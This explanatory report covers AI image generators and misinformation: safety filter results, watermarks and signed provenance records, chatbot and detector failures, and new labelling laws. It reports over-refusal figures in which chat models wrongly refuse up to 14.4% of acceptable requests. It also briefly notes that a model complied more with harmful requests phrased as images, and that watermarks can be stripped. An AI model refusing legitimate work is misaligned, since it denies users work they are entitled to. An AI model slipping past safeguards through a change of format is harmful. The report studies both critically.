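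A failure rate below 1% is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's finding in October that OpenAI's generator made false images about midterm candidates for 80% of NewsGuard's prompts. Different prompts explain some of the gap, but the definition of failure probably matters more. OpenAI counts images that break its policies, while NewsGuard counts images that support a false claim. The card has several categories, including sexual, hateful, violent and political images, but none specifically for deception. Fabricated pictures of real people come under "other", where the failure rates were 1.64% and 1.53%. The card therefore shows that the filters enforce OpenAI's rules well in the company's own tests, but not that those rules cover most deceptive pictures.

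Google describes similar precautions. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* mentions safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. When Xie and colleagues tested this model, it complied with harmful requests far more often if they asked for an image instead of text. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* points to a policy that prohibits misinformation and misrepresentation. Like OpenAI's usage policies, this policy sets rules for customers but doesn't itself block a picture.

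### How many legitimate requests do filters refuse?

Over-refusal is the share of acceptable requests that a product refuses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports both over-refusal and unsafe output for the company's image generator, launched in March 2025. OpenAI tested its prompt and output filters alone, and then with the chat model also able to refuse requests.

| Test prompts | Safeguards | Unsafe output | Acceptable requests refused |
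|---|---|---:|---:|
| Written by human testers | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Written by human testers | Filters and chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | Filters only | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Generated automatically | Filters and chat model | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Based on real-world use | Filters and chat model | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse lowered unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points but raised wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. That's a poor trade-off unless the prevented images were very harmful. On prompts based on real-world use, both figures changed by only 0.3 points.

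The human testers were looking for weaknesses, so their prompts were probably closer to the limits of OpenAI's policies than ordinary requests are. The real-world figures are a better guide to the inconvenience for an average user. But satirists, news illustrators and teachers ask for pictures of politicians, crimes and forged documents much more often than other people do, so their refusal rate could be closer to the human testers' 14.4%.

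People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. If each image came from one request and the 0.3-point increase in wrongful refusals still applied, the tools would wrongly refuse about 12 million more requests a week. The products have changed since 2025, so this gives only a sense of scale.

In 2025, OpenAI relaxed its limits on public figures to allow pictures of adults who hadn't opted out, citing educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Other products had broader limits when Choi and colleagues tested them. Midjourney didn't support pictures of 17 of the 36 public figures in the test, and an earlier version of Nano Banana didn't support 14. Such limits are simple and hard to bypass by rewording a prompt, but they block harmless caricatures as well as fake pictures of an arrest.

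The system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 report unsafe output but not refusals of harmless requests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the products' safety comes from better judgement and how much from refusing more.

Some safeguards work without refusing the request. ChatGPT, for example, has responded to requests for images of election fraud with cartoons, which a satirist can still use. For charts, a warning about a truncated axis looks more promising than the guard prompt and extra training that *ChartAttack* tested.

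### How signed records and hidden watermarks work

Safeguards applied after generation help people find out where a fake came from, but they don't stop anyone from making one. OpenAI now adds two kinds of provenance data to its images. One is a signed record that follows C2PA, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The other is SynthID, a hidden watermark developed by Google DeepMind.

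A C2PA record travels with the file as metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture. When an image generator finishes a picture, it writes a short record stating, for example, that an AI model made it. It calculates a hash of the file's contents, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters them. It adds the hash to the record and signs the record with a private key, a number that only the company behind the generator holds. A certificate links the company's name to a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature but not to create one.

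To check the picture, a viewer's software calculates the hash again. If F is the file, the record passes when

H(F) = h, and the signature on the record is valid

where H is the hash calculation and h is the hash in the record. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record that refers to the earlier one, so the file builds up a history.

A valid provenance record proves that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture shows a real event. Someone could display a fake on a screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The photograph would then have an accurate record that it was taken by a camera.

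Google DeepMind describes SynthID as an invisible watermark embedded directly in the image. Developers usually create watermarks of this type by training two neural networks together, one to make tiny changes to the pixels and the other to detect them. During training, they also crop, compress and recolour the marked images so that the detector learns to recognise a pattern that survives these edits.

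A simplified example shows why a damaged watermark can still be convincing. Suppose a watermark contains 50 bits, each 0 or 1, and the detector reports a match if it reads at least 40 correctly. An unmarked picture would match each bit about half the time by chance. If the bits are independent, the probability of 40 or more matches is

[C(50, 40) + C(50, 41) + … + C(50, 50)] ÷ 2^50 ≈ 0.000012

or about one in 84,000. A marked picture can lose ten of its bits to compression and still count as a match.

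A watermark match is strong evidence that a product using that watermark made or edited the picture, but it doesn't show how much the product changed. If someone uses an AI tool to brighten a genuine photograph, the result may carry the same watermark as a fully generated image. A person embarrassed by the photograph could then cite the watermark as proof that the photograph is fake.

### Where the labels get lost

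Signed metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, many messaging apps and social networks remove it when they compress a picture, and anyone can delete it on purpose. A hidden watermark usually survives a screenshot, but heavy editing can damage it, and researchers have shown that determined attackers can remove many kinds of watermark. OpenAI therefore uses both methods, while acknowledging that no single solution is enough.

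Detection also depends on companies cooperating, since each watermark needs its own detector. OpenAI used internal tools to check the watermark in ChatGPT Images 2.0. Images 2.5 switched to SynthID, which should make it easier to build one detector for several companies' images. People who run an open-weight model can turn the watermark off if the software adds it as a separate step.

A missing label doesn't show whether a picture is real, because the picture could have come from a camera, from a model that doesn't add watermarks, or from a copy that lost its label. Labels might even make unlabeled fakes more convincing, if people get used to seeing "AI-generated" on fakes and start to trust anything without it.

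Even when a label stays attached to deceptive content, it doesn't fully protect people. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, telling people in advance that a video was a deepfake removed only about 60% of its effect on their judgement of guilt.

Provenance data can't show whether a chart is misleading. An assistant could plot the same sales figures on an axis that starts at zero and on one that starts at 48, and both files would correctly carry the same provenance label. Charts drawn by ordinary plotting software may have no watermark.

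### Do chatbots and detection tools find the fakes?

Many people now ask chatbots whether a picture is real. In *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, Ahmed (2026) reported on October 5 that most chatbots weren't looking for the digital labels that California had required since August. Later that month, Ahmed wrote that the Brennan Center had repeated its detection test after the law took effect, and the chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images.

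Chatbots' failure to recognize AI-generated pictures should be easier to fix than most failures. A chatbot that judges a picture by its appearance has to guess, and its guesses will get worse as generators improve. If it first checks for a signed record and a known watermark, it can be nearly certain about pictures that still carry them. The companies already have the tools for this, so they mainly need to connect them to the chatbots and explain that a picture without a record or watermark isn't necessarily genuine.

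Chatbots also have trouble with real photographs. The Tow Center asked seven of them to verify ten pictures taken by photojournalists, and none identified where the pictures came from, according to an AFP report published by RNZ (2025). Provenance data from AI companies wouldn't help verify those pictures, since no AI product made them. AFP also traced a fake photograph with more than a million views to a web developer who had made it with Nano Banana "for fun". The developer added an "AI generated" label to the post only after seeing how widely it had spread.

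Published fact-checks only sometimes improve chatbots' answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its corrections. Grok and one Gemini model later used the corrections to identify AI images of the Earth as fake, but two other Gemini models kept giving wrong information.

Specialised detectors can instead mistake authentic images for AI-generated ones. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five detectors and found that together they made this mistake on 13.33% of authentic images, while one made it on 40%.

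That error rate is a serious problem when most pictures are real. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and a detector catches them all. With a false alarm rate of 13.33%, it would also flag 120 of the 900 real ones, so fewer than half of its warnings would be correct. Blachez and colleagues warn that people can use such errors to dispute real evidence, which adds to the liar's dividend. A watermark detector can have far fewer false alarms because it checks for a deliberately added signal rather than a suspicious appearance.

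### What the new labelling laws require

The *California AI Transparency Act*, which the governor approved in September 2024, took effect on August 2, 2026. It originally covered companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly users. These companies must offer a detection tool and add provenance data to images, video and audio, but not text, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains.

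The Act requires companies to add a hidden label, but a visible one appears only if the user chooses it, according to a legal summary by Mayer Brown (2025). Someone who wants to deceive people won't choose it, so the law relies on hidden data that viewers can't see without a tool. Google could stop putting a visible watermark on Gemini's images without obviously breaking the law.

Early compliance was incomplete, and Compliance Week reported that several platforms still lacked a detection tool. The publication Indicator, working with the digital rights group WITNESS, examined tools from 13 companies and concluded in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* that the tools need work. The chatbots' failures in the Brennan Center's test aren't necessarily violations, because a company can offer its detection tool separately from its chatbot.

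California's SB 1000, enacted on September 30, 2026 and effective immediately, removed the one-million-user threshold from the state's AI transparency requirements and rewrote the rules on detection and provenance, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Small companies that offer an image or voice generator in California now have to comply too.

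An earlier amendment is aimed at open-weight models. From January 1, 2027, websites that offer generative models for download must not knowingly provide ones that don't add the required disclosures. That could make unmarked models harder to find, but it can't stop someone from removing the watermarking step after downloading a model. Later stages of the law cover social media and recording devices, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

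The EU's rules started on the same day as California's. Maxwell (2026) reports in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that State Senator Josh Becker, who co-wrote the California law, had worked with EU lawmakers on it. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can read and detect. This requirement covers text, which California's law does not, as well as images, video and audio. Generators already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

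Article 50 also requires organisations and professionals who publish a deepfake to disclose that it's artificial. For work that is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment, so a film could mention its generated scenes in the credits. This reduces the burden on honest creators, but scammers will ignore the duty. The machine-readable mark matters more for scams because the generator adds it automatically.

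The United States has no comparable federal law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that Congress has limited its work on AI-generated images to sexual abuse. In May 2025, President Trump signed a ban on publishing sexually explicit images without consent, including AI forgeries. Connecticut, Utah and Washington passed labelling laws in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *New laws require labels on AI-generated content* (2026).

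### Election deepfakes in US courts

States have had more trouble banning deceptive election content itself. In 2024, California passed two such laws. AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people who, close to an election, maliciously distributed deceptive media about candidates or voting. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label such material.

Christopher Kohls, who had published a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both AB 2655 and AB 2839, and the social network X joined the case against AB 2655. In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez temporarily blocked most of AB 2839, which allowed parody only with a label in text at least as large as the largest text in the video. On Kohls's video, that label would have filled the screen.

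In August 2025, Mendez struck down both laws. AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, which protects political speech, including much that is false.

In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend a Minnesota law that makes some election deepfakes a crime. The judge found that one challenger, Kohls, lacked standing and that the other, a state legislator, had waited too long, but didn't decide whether the law was constitutional. X filed its own challenge that April.

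These rulings make it risky for a state to broadly ban deceptive political videos, but they don't protect fraud or defamation, which were already illegal before deepfakes. Rules requiring hidden provenance data could also face challenges, since they make companies attach information to their products. But these rules should be easier to defend, because no official has to decide whether a video is false, malicious or a joke.
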